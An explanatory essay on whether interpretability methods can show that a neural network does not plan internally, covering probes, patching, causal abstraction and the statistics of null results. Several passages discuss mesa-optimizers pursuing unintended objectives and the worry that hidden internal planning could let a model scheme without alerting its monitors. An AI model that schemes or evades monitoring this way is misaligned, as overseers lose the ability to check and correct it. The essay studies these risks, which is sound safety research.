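# Can interpretability show that a neural network does not plan internally?

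## Internal planning and the tools used to look for it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Many of its results on planning are positive. Researchers have found representations of future moves inside networks that play chess or solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025), and signs of something similar in language models. Some AI safety arguments depend on the opposite result, that a given network does no planning of its own. It is much less clear whether the same methods can show this.

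### Networks and forward passes

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a huge number of examples until the outputs score well. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations, and one complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. Since the weights stay the same from one run to the next and only the activations change with the input, any plan the network works out for a particular problem has to be somewhere in the activations.

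Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this list, the residual stream, as a shared channel to which every layer adds its results:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

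Attention brings in information from other positions, which in a language model are always earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this step in detail. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

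This loop allows a model to represent more than the next token but does not require it to. Attention at later positions can use activations from earlier ones, so a plan that forms at one token could shape a sentence many tokens later without ever appearing in the text.

### Three ways through a maze

Suppose a program has to leave a small maze and outputs one step at a time. One corridor runs east from its starting cell, towards the exit, but ends at a wall after four cells. Another runs west, bends north and loops round to the exit, so the right first step is west, away from the exit.

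A program that searches generates several candidate continuations while running, evaluates them and chooses among them. At a fork between an eastern and a western corridor, for example, it would extend a route down each, find that the eastern one is closed, and step west.

Look-ahead is a weaker notion, in which the program represents a future step, such as the bend it will reach in three moves, and uses that representation to choose its present step. It may never have represented the eastern corridor. Any program that searches over routes also looks ahead, but a program can look ahead along a single route without searching.

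Amortized planning produces a planner's answer without any search at run time. For example, a route-finder solves a million mazes in advance by comparing routes, and a network trained on the solutions learns to associate certain arrangements of walls with "west". The network may have learned a heuristic bundle, which is a set of many simple rules whose outputs are added together. One rule might favour the direction of the exit, while a stronger one counts against corridors with a closed end.

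All of these programs print "west", and they may well agree on every maze a tester tries. For this reason, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined optimization by internal structure rather than behaviour. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap. Its designer did the searching, and the cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably without running any search of its own.

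*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in text by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of some later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to produce a context that the word fits (backward planning). For example, to continue the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly with "an", the model needs "accountant" in some form before it writes the article. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause "Austin" two tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen would not count this as planning, because the representation did not cause the model to write "is", which would have followed whatever the capital was.

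A model can meet both conditions without considering any alternative to "accountant", so their definition covers look-ahead but not search. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) separately measures how far ahead a model's computations reach and how far the model takes other valid continuations into account. The paper found that models retain information about correct continuations they do not use. This is suggestive of search, but retaining an alternative is not the same as evaluating it.

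### Tools for looking inside

A researcher studying the maze network can test whether its activations contain information about the route, and whether the network uses that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "planning-compatible representations" for information that a probe can detect, and "causally active planning sites" for places where changing the activations changes the output. Much of the disagreement over whether a network plans is about which of these a given tool can establish.

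A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to read one chosen fact from activations. On the maze network, it might use the activations from before the first move to predict which cell the network will occupy three moves later. If the probe is accurate on new mazes, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though continuing the series takes no planning. A failed probe is even less conclusive, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

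Ablation tests whether a network uses a given component. The researcher replaces the component's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, then lets the rest of the forward pass run normally. If the maze network now moves east into the dead end, its correct step depended on that component. If it still moves west, the network may not use the component, or another part may carry the same information.

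In activation patching the replacement values come from another run. Take two mazes that differ by one wall, so that west is right in one and east in the other. The researcher saves the activations at some layer and position while the network handles the eastern maze, inserts them into a run on the western maze, and measures

effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

where M is a score such as the network's preference for west over east. A large effect shows that this site carries a difference between the mazes and that the network uses it. It doesn't show what the difference is. The site could hold a route, or it could hold the position of a wall from which later layers work out the step, and a researcher needs more carefully matched mazes to tell the two apart.

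With steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations instead of replacing them. A common method is to take the average activations on mazes where the network goes west, subtract the average on mazes where it goes east, and add some multiple of the result during a new run. If the network then turns west more often, the direction has a causal influence on its steps. This is evidence that the network uses the direction, but Barez and colleagues point out that steering can work through pathways that have little to do with how the network normally produces the behaviour.

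All of these methods require the researcher to know roughly where or what to look for. Sparse autoencoders relax that requirement. They are based on the idea of superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains superposition as a network storing more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, where a feature is a direction that stands for some concept. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. This can be written h ≈ Dz, where h is the activations, D is the dictionary and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, also through a few active features, so its features describe a step of the computation and not just a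 state.

An active feature shows that information is present, but its label may overstate what the feature does. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), researchers applied sparse autoencoders to transformers that solve mazes and identified features for the connections between cells, which together make up a map. A network needs something like a map to plan a route, but it could just as well use the map as input to a set of heuristics.

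Researchers combine these tools to test whether a model uses the features found inside it. Hanna and Ameisen did this with the "accountant" prompts on five models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders to look for features of the planned word that were already active at "is", before the article. When a model had chosen the right article, they set those features to zero, which made that article less likely. When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which made the correct article much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features brought no such improvement. These effects appeared for words that take "an", but both interventions had almost no effect for words that take "a", the more common article. A study that tested only "a" words would have found features for the planned word but almost no evidence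 that the model used them.

### Why absence matters

One line of argument divides AI systems into tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, apparently introduced it in July 2011, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which is very good at planning routes but displays them to the user and does not drive there, as the reference entry *Tool AI* explains. Another version of the argument counts a network as an agent if it plans internally and as a tool if it does not.

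These versions give different answers. Google Maps works out routes, so the internal criterion would class it as an agent, even though Karnofsky uses it as an example of a tool. Other sources don't equate agency with planning either. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) lists planning as one of six relevant abilities, along with self-awareness, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) includes long-term planning in a loose cluster of properties and notes that no definition of an AI agent is widely accepted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates an agent with the tree search of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, but defines agency by behaviour, as continuing to steer outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. By that definition, a maze network that always reaches the exit has some agency regardless of its internal computation, so proving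 that it never searches would not show that it is a tool.

Hubinger and colleagues give a better reason to care whether a network plans internally. Training searches through possible weight settings for a network that scores well. They call the training procedure the base optimizer. If it produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and it selects its outputs by a mesa-objective that no programmer wrote down. Their illustration also uses mazes. A system learns to reach doors, and in training every door is red. It might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

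Hubinger and colleagues therefore worried that a network might optimize without anyone intending it to, and that it might optimize for the wrong objective. Showing that a network runs no search would address both worries, since it would then have no mesa-objective to get wrong. They also raise the possibility of preventing mesa-optimizers from arising in the first place. But they concede in a footnote that the real concern is a system that pushes coherently towards an unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

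Despite that gap, researchers have good reason to want to know whether a network plans. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on his work in progress, Garriga-Alonso described the study of planning as a way of "empirically testing mesa-optimizers". In his opinion, planning towards poorly understood long-term goals is the most likely source of existential risk without human intervention. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, so these tests cannot rule out planning. They list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks for which the field most needs methods that examine a network's internals.

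### The question

Today's leading models do much of their planning in text that a person or another program can read, writing out steps, checking them and revising them before acting. Internal planning is look-ahead or search that happens in the activations and is never written out. Hanna and Ameisen raise the safety concern that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors. Training can also change how much planning is written out. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a training method that has a language model run its hidden states several steps ahead without committing to any visible token, and reports better results on structured puzzles such as Sudoku.

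The question, then, is whether interpretability can support an absence claim, which says that a specified network, on specified inputs, contains no mechanism of a specified kind above a specified size within a forward pass. For the maze network, the claim might be that, on mazes of up to 49 cells, no mechanism decides the first step in more than 1% of mazes by comparing two or more routes. Each of these details matters, because a network could search only in larger mazes, look ahead along one route without comparing it with others, or search only in the rare maze where its heuristics tie.

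## Why absence is harder to show than presence

A researcher can show that the maze network plans by demonstrating one planning mechanism, in one place, on some mazes. Showing that it does not plan requires ruling out every mechanism that would count as planning, at every layer and position, in every way the activations could encode it, on every maze the claim covers. In logic, the first is an existential claim, which one example can prove, and the second is a universal claim, which needs an argument that covers every case.

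### One mechanism against all of them

Demonstrating even one mechanism takes some care. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe trained to detect parts of speech may instead be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. Interventions can mislead as well. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, then tested whether the models' explanations of their answers drew on that sentence. In one model, a direction that encoded the endorsed option affected the output more than a random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the option, produced 61 to 76% of the same effect.

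Finding a mechanism that survives controls like these establishes presence, even if many searches elsewhere in the network have failed. A failed search doesn't establish absence, because the information could still lie along other directions, in a nonlinear code, or in components that nobody tested. For Eftekharizadeh, a failed search supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the intervention, site, strength and output measure used.

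He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how much harder it is to establish a universal claim. They studied attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention, in seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They copied the activations of a few heads from one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer. If it switched on more than a given share of prompts, such as 90%, those heads were sufficient to carry the answer.

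To certify that a small set of heads was sufficient, the researchers needed one good candidate. They used about eight million interventions on saved activations to find candidates, but the guarantee did not depend on how they found them, and certifying a claim took between 32 and 45,000 fresh interventions. To certify that no smaller set was sufficient, they had to rule out every one. That took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. The number of combinations grows quickly with set size, from 56,280 pairs to about 6.3 million triples in a model with 336 heads.

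Universal claims about a network can sometimes be certified. He et al. certified all 118 that they audited. This was possible because they could list everything they had to rule out, which was each attention head and each pair of heads in a model, but there is no such list of the forms a plan could take.

### What an absence claim has to specify

With K for the kind of mechanism, N for the network, X for the inputs and ε for the minimum size, an absence claim has the form:

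for every mechanism m of kind K in N, the size of m on X is less than ε

"Size" also needs a definition, such as the share of mazes in which the mechanism determines the first step. A single mechanism of size ε or more makes the claim false.

A claim that a network does not plan has to specify the network's exact weights. He et al. examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91 to 99% accurate at identifying which person in a sentence receives something. One attention head could carry the answer in two of the models, while four models needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. The mechanism also changed within a single run. The share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while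 accuracy stayed between 94 and 100%. A null result for one saved version of a network is therefore weak evidence about a version with more training, even if the two behave alike.

The inputs and the minimum size belong together, because a researcher can rarely test every input. He and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials needed to certify a claim is at least

log(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. D* is the information per trial that separates the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim would be false. If D* is zero, no amount of testing is enough.

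Suppose a perfect test reveals whether the maze network compared routes on any given maze, and the network never compares them. The claim is that it compares routes in fewer than 1% of mazes. The most similar network that would falsify this compares them in exactly 1%, so D* is −log(0.99), or about 0.01. With α at 5%, the researcher needs about 300 randomly chosen mazes. A minimum size of 0.1% raises the number to about 3,000, and a minimum of one in a million raises it to about 3 million. With no minimum size, a network that compares routes in any fraction of mazes, however small, would falsify the claim. D* is then zero, and testing can settle the claim only if the researcher tries every maze.

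Biologists have the same problem when they want to report that a treatment does nothing. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, which require researchers to choose the smallest meaningful effect in advance. In an invented example, a researcher compares the heart rates of red deer while walking and while rutting, and decides beforehand that a difference under 10 beats per minute does not matter. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference (p = 0.245), but that alone is not evidence that the rates are the same. The equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference of 10 beats or more in both directions. If they rule it out in only one direction, the result is inconclusive. Researchers running an ablation study could likewise choose, before the ablation, the smallest change in output that would count as a sign of planning.

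### How far a null result moves the odds

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a network contains a planning mechanism of the stated kind and size and that it does not. The available test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 200 such networks, half of which plan, the expected results are:

| | Detection | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 networks that plan | 80 | 20 |
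| 100 networks that do not | 5 | 95 |
| Probability of planning, given the result | 80/85 = 94% | 20/115 = 17% |

A detection takes the researcher from 50% to 94%, while a null result leaves a probability of about one in six that the network plans. In terms of odds, a null result multiplies the odds of planning by

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

A sensitivity of 80% is, if anything, an optimistic assumption. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a positive control for an ablation test on Pythia-160m, using directions chosen for their effect on the probability of a particular word. The test detected these directions 79% of the time at one layer and 100% of the time at another. In the larger Pythia-410m, ablating such directions failed to have the intended effect too often for the control to give a usable detection rate. A plan is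 probably harder to detect than a direction chosen for its influence on the next word.

Eliminating false alarms would lower the probability of planning after a null result only from 17.4% to 16.7%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 with one test would require a sensitivity of about 99.9%. The requirement for showing presence is just as strict, since reaching 999 in 1,000 from one detection would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. In practice, though, a detection is easier to check because it gives the researcher a particular component to ablate, patch and steer, and each experiment can expose a false alarm. After a null result, the researcher has no component to examine and can only search elsewhere or try another method.

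Repeated null results can make planning very unlikely if the tests are independent, meaning that a mechanism missed by one test is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. Four null results from tests like this one would reduce the probability of planning to about 1 in 500, and five would reduce it to about 1 in 2,400.

Interpretability tests are seldom independent in this sense. Suppose that all five are linear probes, and that 10 of the 100 networks that plan encode their plans in a way no linear probe can detect. Each test could still have a sensitivity of 80%. But those 10 networks are as likely to give null results as the 100 that do not plan, so the probability of planning can never fall below 10/110, or about 9%, even after a thousand null results. To reach 1 in 1,000, the researcher would need reason to believe that at most about one plan in a thousand is undetectable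 by every test in the set. In the extreme case, two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in a family. *SIFT* (2026), which concerns the written reasoning of language models, includes a proof that further observations from that family cannot then distinguish them.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a researcher thought planning was before the test. The same null result lowers an estimate of 10% to about 2%, and an estimate of 90% to about 65%, so two researchers who agree on how reliable the test is can still disagree about whether the network is likely to plan.

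### When two states give the same reading

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a related limit by logic alone, without probabilities. The theory describes an observer by a partition of all the inputs, where each cell contains inputs the observer cannot tell apart. Any conclusion the observer draws must be the same for every input in a cell.

Behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but not that it lacks one. A model can't answer two inputs differently unless it can tell them apart, but a model that draws finer distinctions than its examiner can ignore some of them and answer as a coarser model would.

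Mahran's Corollary 16 applies the idea to probes. Let φ(s) be a network's internal representation of an input s, and let p(φ(s)) be a probe's reading of it. Then:

- If p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), the two representations differ.
- If p(φ(s₁)) = p(φ(s₂)), they may or may not differ, whenever p gives the same reading for two different representations that the network can produce.

The proof relies only on the fact that a probe is a function. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so different readings must come from different representations. But it can also give the same output for different inputs, so matching readings don't show that the representations match. For example, a probe that predicts which of 49 cells the maze network will occupy in three moves has only 49 possible readings, so some must repeat across thousands of mazes. It could output "cell 12" both when the network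 has compared two routes and when it has followed a rule about dead ends.

A probe that loses no information is an exception. If it gives a different reading for every representation the network can produce, equal readings do prove equal representations. Mahran limits this to the representation that the probe reads, so such a probe at one token's position would not show whether the representations at other positions are equal.

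The result weakens absence claims less than it first appears to, partly because it treats readings as exact. For almost any choice of weights, a probe that outputs an unrounded weighted sum would give slightly different numbers for any two different representations. Strictly speaking, it would lose no information, but the differences might be too small to interpret or to separate from noise. In practice, a difference is useful only if it is large enough compared with the noise, and Mahran leaves open whether the theory extends to graded perception of this kind.

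The corollary also applies to any difference between representations, and many differences have nothing to do with planning. A researcher therefore does not need to prove two representations identical to rule out planning. The corollary rules out proof but still allows evidence. A probe that merges some representations may still detect most plans, and if it does, a null result should lower the probability of planning by the same calculation as before.

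A different kind of measurement can sometimes distinguish mechanisms that a probe can't tell apart. In small networks that He and colleagues built with some unrecorded units, recordings of any length left part of the mechanism undetermined. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand, once, removed the ambiguity.

### Absence of evidence

If a planning mechanism would make a detection more likely, then a null result is evidence against planning. The fall from 50% to 17% is evidence of this kind, and its strength depends on the test's sensitivity. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which *Replication of null results* traces to the title of a 1995 paper by Douglas Altman and Martin Bland, is therefore wrong when taken literally. Halsey cites a proposal by the statistician Richard Royall to call evidence moderately strong when it favours one hypothesis by a factor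 of 8, and strong at 32. One null result from the 80% test favours absence by a factor of 4.75, two independent ones by about 23, and three by about 107.

When a test is much less sensitive, a null result is almost no evidence of absence, even though a detection is strong evidence of presence. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a way to audit language models for an advantage on the published form of benchmark questions. In simulated audits of 200 school mathematics problems, its strictest rule flagged a planted ten-point advantage only 5% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. Starting from even odds, a detection would raise the probability of an advantage to about 93%, while a null result would lower it to about 49%. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports a worse case inside a network, where a measurement indicated absence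 at a position where it also could not pick out its own positive control, so the null result there is no evidence of absence.

Not everyone accepts probabilities as the right way to judge missing evidence. Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that researchers who study the ancient Earth treat missing evidence as informative even when they did not much expect to find any. Brewer considers this reasonable because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason to use an insensitive test's null result as a guide to further work. If a linear probe finds no route in the maze network, the obvious next hypothesis is that the network encodes the route nonlinearly, which a researcher can test. But being a useful guide does not make the null result stronger evidence that the network has no route, and a safety argument that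 depends on absence needs that evidence.

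## What would count as search inside a network

An absence claim says that a network lacks some kind of mechanism, and for the maze network that mechanism has mostly been search. The definition of search is clear enough for an ordinary program, because someone reading the code can point to the list of candidates and the line that scores them. Inside a network, the definition doesn't specify what a candidate would look like, or whether two routes count as evaluated if one simply reaches the exit first.

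### Four components

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four components that a search algorithm requires: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states reachable from each state, a heuristic for deciding which states to expand, and a value function for choosing a plan when the search ends. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, expands the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, then chooses between finished routes by their actual length. The chess engine Stockfish uses rules for ordering and pruning moves to decide what to expand, and a learned evaluation to score the positions where it stops.

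A network could plan with some of the four missing, or present only in an unusual form, so showing that one is missing does not establish that the network doesn't plan.

A planner must represent something about the problem, but not necessarily the situations it might end up in. One procedure for solving mazes without closed loops blocks off every cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the exit, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example maze, it blocks the far end of the eastern corridor, then the cell before that, and after four rounds only the western route is left. This is planning without search. The procedure looks ahead, because it works out a route while running and uses it to choose the first step, but it never represents the traveller anywhere except at the start and has no candidate routes to score.

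A planner can also work without a full transition model. A network could retrieve a few complete routes learned in training, check each against the walls of the present maze and choose the one that fits best. This is search because the network generates, evaluates and chooses between candidates, even though no part of it computes which cell a given step leads to. Taufeeque and colleagues found only "some components" of a transition model in their network, which plays Sokoban.

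The expansion heuristic is the easiest to drop. A program that extends every route by one cell per round needs no rule for choosing which to extend, and this method suits a network that processes all the cells in parallel.

Search needs some way to evaluate its options (a value function), but a network does not have to store that evaluation as a number. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network's activations do not track route length, even though training penalized the network for every step it took. The network still generally prefers shorter routes, because its routes grow by a few squares in each round of computation and the shorter one connects first. Someone who looked only for an activation that tracks route length could wrongly conclude that the network has no preference between long and short routes.

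Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer, despite its partial transition model and unusual value function. A stricter reader could use the same evidence to claim that the network contains no mechanism with all four components in full. They would disagree about K, not about the weights. For the safety worry about mesa-optimizers, the looser definition seems better to me on logical grounds, because a preference built into the timing of a computation can be wrong just as easily as one written into a score.

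### Search without a search module

A program usually implements search in a single function that it can call repeatedly. Looking for a search module in a network assumes that training produces the same arrangement, and there are good reasons to doubt this for transformers.

During a forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers, and each layer has its own weights. To evaluate routes at five successive stages, a transformer would need to learn five separate copies of the evaluation, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. These constraints favour shortcuts. A maze network might extend both corridors by two cells and then apply a learned rule about how corridors of that shape usually end. It would be partly searching and partly using heuristics. Networks can combine the two in any proportion, and there is no obvious point at which the mixture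 starts to count as search.

The candidates may also be hard to recognize. A chess player who asks how to stop a threat to the queen has excluded most moves without listing them. Similarly, if every route to the exit passes through one of two gaps in a long wall, a maze network could compare the gaps without ever representing a whole route. A probe trained to read out routes would miss this comparison.

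However, a system that pursues many different goals can't have one goal built into its search, so it needs some way to take the goal as input, which would tend to keep the goal separate from the search. Superposition may also leave enough room for several copies of a useful procedure. The argument about copies does not apply to recurrent networks, including the Sokoban one, because they run the same weights repeatedly.

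Nobody has settled which of these pressures is stronger in large language models, so a claim that a network does not search has to allow for both. Suppose that half of all searching networks keep their search in a recognizable module, and that a test detects every such module and never raises a false alarm. The test still detects only half of the networks that search. If a network was equally likely to search or not before the test, a null result leaves a one in three probability that it searches.

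### Matching a network to an algorithm

A researcher can compare the network's computation with a whole algorithm rather than rely on finding a module. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the two match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it to define implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the activations have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the variables.

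Suppose a search algorithm for the maze has a variable E, which records whether the eastern route is open. The researcher runs the algorithm on one maze, the base, but overwrites E with the value it takes on another maze, the source, and notes which step the algorithm now chooses. The researcher then does the equivalent to the network. Let h(base) and h(source) be the activations at some layer, and let φ be an invertible function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates, some of them assigned to E. The altered activations are

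h* = φ⁻¹(E-coordinates of φ(h(source)), other coordinates of φ(h(base)))

and the forward pass continues from h*. This is activation patching in coordinates of the researcher's choosing. The share of base and source pairs on which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy. In practice, researchers often train φ to make this share as high as possible.

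The result depends heavily on which functions φ may be. A maze of two steps is enough to show this. Each corridor is two cells long, and its second cell is either open or walled, which gives four possible mazes. The search algorithm checks both corridors, stores the results as E and W (1 for open, 0 for walled), and then goes east if E is 1, west if only W is 1, and nowhere if both are 0. Two networks give the right answer on all four mazes:

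- The comparing network follows each corridor and stores the results in two units, p = E + W and q = W − E. Later layers work out the step from p and q.
- The lookup network has four units, one for each maze. Each switches on only for its own maze and adds one vote for the answer that training stored there.

Under the strictest rule, each variable must correspond to a single unit, and neither network matches the algorithm. In the comparing network, p is 1 whichever corridor is the only one open, and q is 0 both when the two corridors are open and when both are walled, so neither unit can represent E. The strict rule is right about the lookup network and wrong about the comparing network.

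If φ may also rotate the activations and assign one direction to each variable, the comparing network matches, because E = (p − q)/2 and W = (p + q)/2. The lookup network still doesn't match, because closing the eastern corridor switches it from one unit to another, and which two units depends on whether the western corridor is open. The switch made when the western corridor is open is at right angles to the one made when it is closed, so no single direction can produce both.

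If φ may be any invertible function, the lookup network also matches the search algorithm. φ can place the network's four states at the corners of a square, with E along one side and W along the other. Copying E from one maze to another then turns off one unit and turns on the unit for the maze with the resulting combination of E and W. That unit always stores the answer the search algorithm would give, so the accuracy is 100%, even though this network never follows a corridor.

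| | One unit per variable | Rotations | Any invertible function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing network | no match | match | match |
| Lookup network | no match | no match | match |

The claim "this network does not search" counts as true of both networks under the strictest mappings and false of both under the loosest. The strictest mappings would also make it count as true of most networks that do search.

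An experiment described by Geiger and colleagues shows how the strict error can happen. A network was trained on two pairs of objects to decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. The obvious algorithm works out each relation and then compares them. Researchers could not find groups of units that represented the two relations, but a rotation of a hidden layer revealed both. If they had looked only at groups of units, they would have wrongly reported that the network did not represent the relations.

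### When any algorithm fits

The error in the other direction is more general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no restriction on φ, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof needs some further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
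- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's variables.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces distinct activations, φ can in effect identify the input from them and run the algorithm itself, as the mapping did for the lookup network. If every output is reachable, φ⁻¹ can then supply activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer.

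Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings, because a theorem about what φ could be does not show that anyone could find it. On the task with two pairs of objects, their small trained networks were over 99% accurate. When the mappings were rotations, the match to the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as though the two relations were no longer there. Flexible nonlinear mappings gave a close to perfect match in every layer, and a match of more than 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

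Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The largest model began to improve at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm before and throughout training.

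The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem strengthens Putnam and Searle's argument, because the mappings it allows respect causal relations and still make every algorithm fit.

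### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such flexible mappings, several explanations that contradict each other may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. One is to check whether "the first and not the second" or "the second and not the first" is true. Another is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The network is so small that the researchers could enumerate its subnetworks and try out the possible explanations.

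They first looked for subnetworks that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. On average, the units in each one could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks trained to do more have fewer alternative explanations. But widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced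 their output.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations can be acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This works for many purposes, but it doesn't help show that a network does not search. Suppose a researcher explains the maze network as a heuristic bundle, and the explanation passes every intervention test. This doesn't establish that search is absent, because a search algorithm might pass the same tests on the same network, and the researcher would know this only after trying it.

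### Which mappings to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. A claim that a network does not search, if based on linear mappings, therefore depends on the assumption that the network would store the relevant variables linearly.

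Linear mappings can also find variables that are not there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. A natural algorithm for this task has a variable for whether to carry a one into the tens column. Rotations could not match this variable to the model. A slightly freer linear mapping, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, matched it well. But when the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The mapping had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that shifts the answer by ten.

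Something similar could happen in the maze network. One direction might record that the western corridor is open, as part of a map, and another might push the output towards "west" for unrelated reasons. A mapping that combined them would make the network appear to evaluate the western route. The paper proves that invertible linear mappings can do this under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations can do it under stricter ones. It concludes that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. It suggests checking whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output.

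Another possible restriction is that a mapping must work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept a very permissive definition of implementation, but argue that a mapping explains a network only if it helps predict what the network will do in cases that weren't used to find the mapping. Sutter and colleagues' language-model mappings had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The two-step maze shows why this test is useful. In the comparing network, the values of p and q on three of the mazes determine their values on the fourth, but in the lookup network, the fourth unit can't be predicted from the first three. A mapping fitted to three mazes in the lookup network therefore has no basis for predicting where the fourth belongs.

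Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give a causal justification for any component it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since two quite different explanations may differ in size by only one unit.

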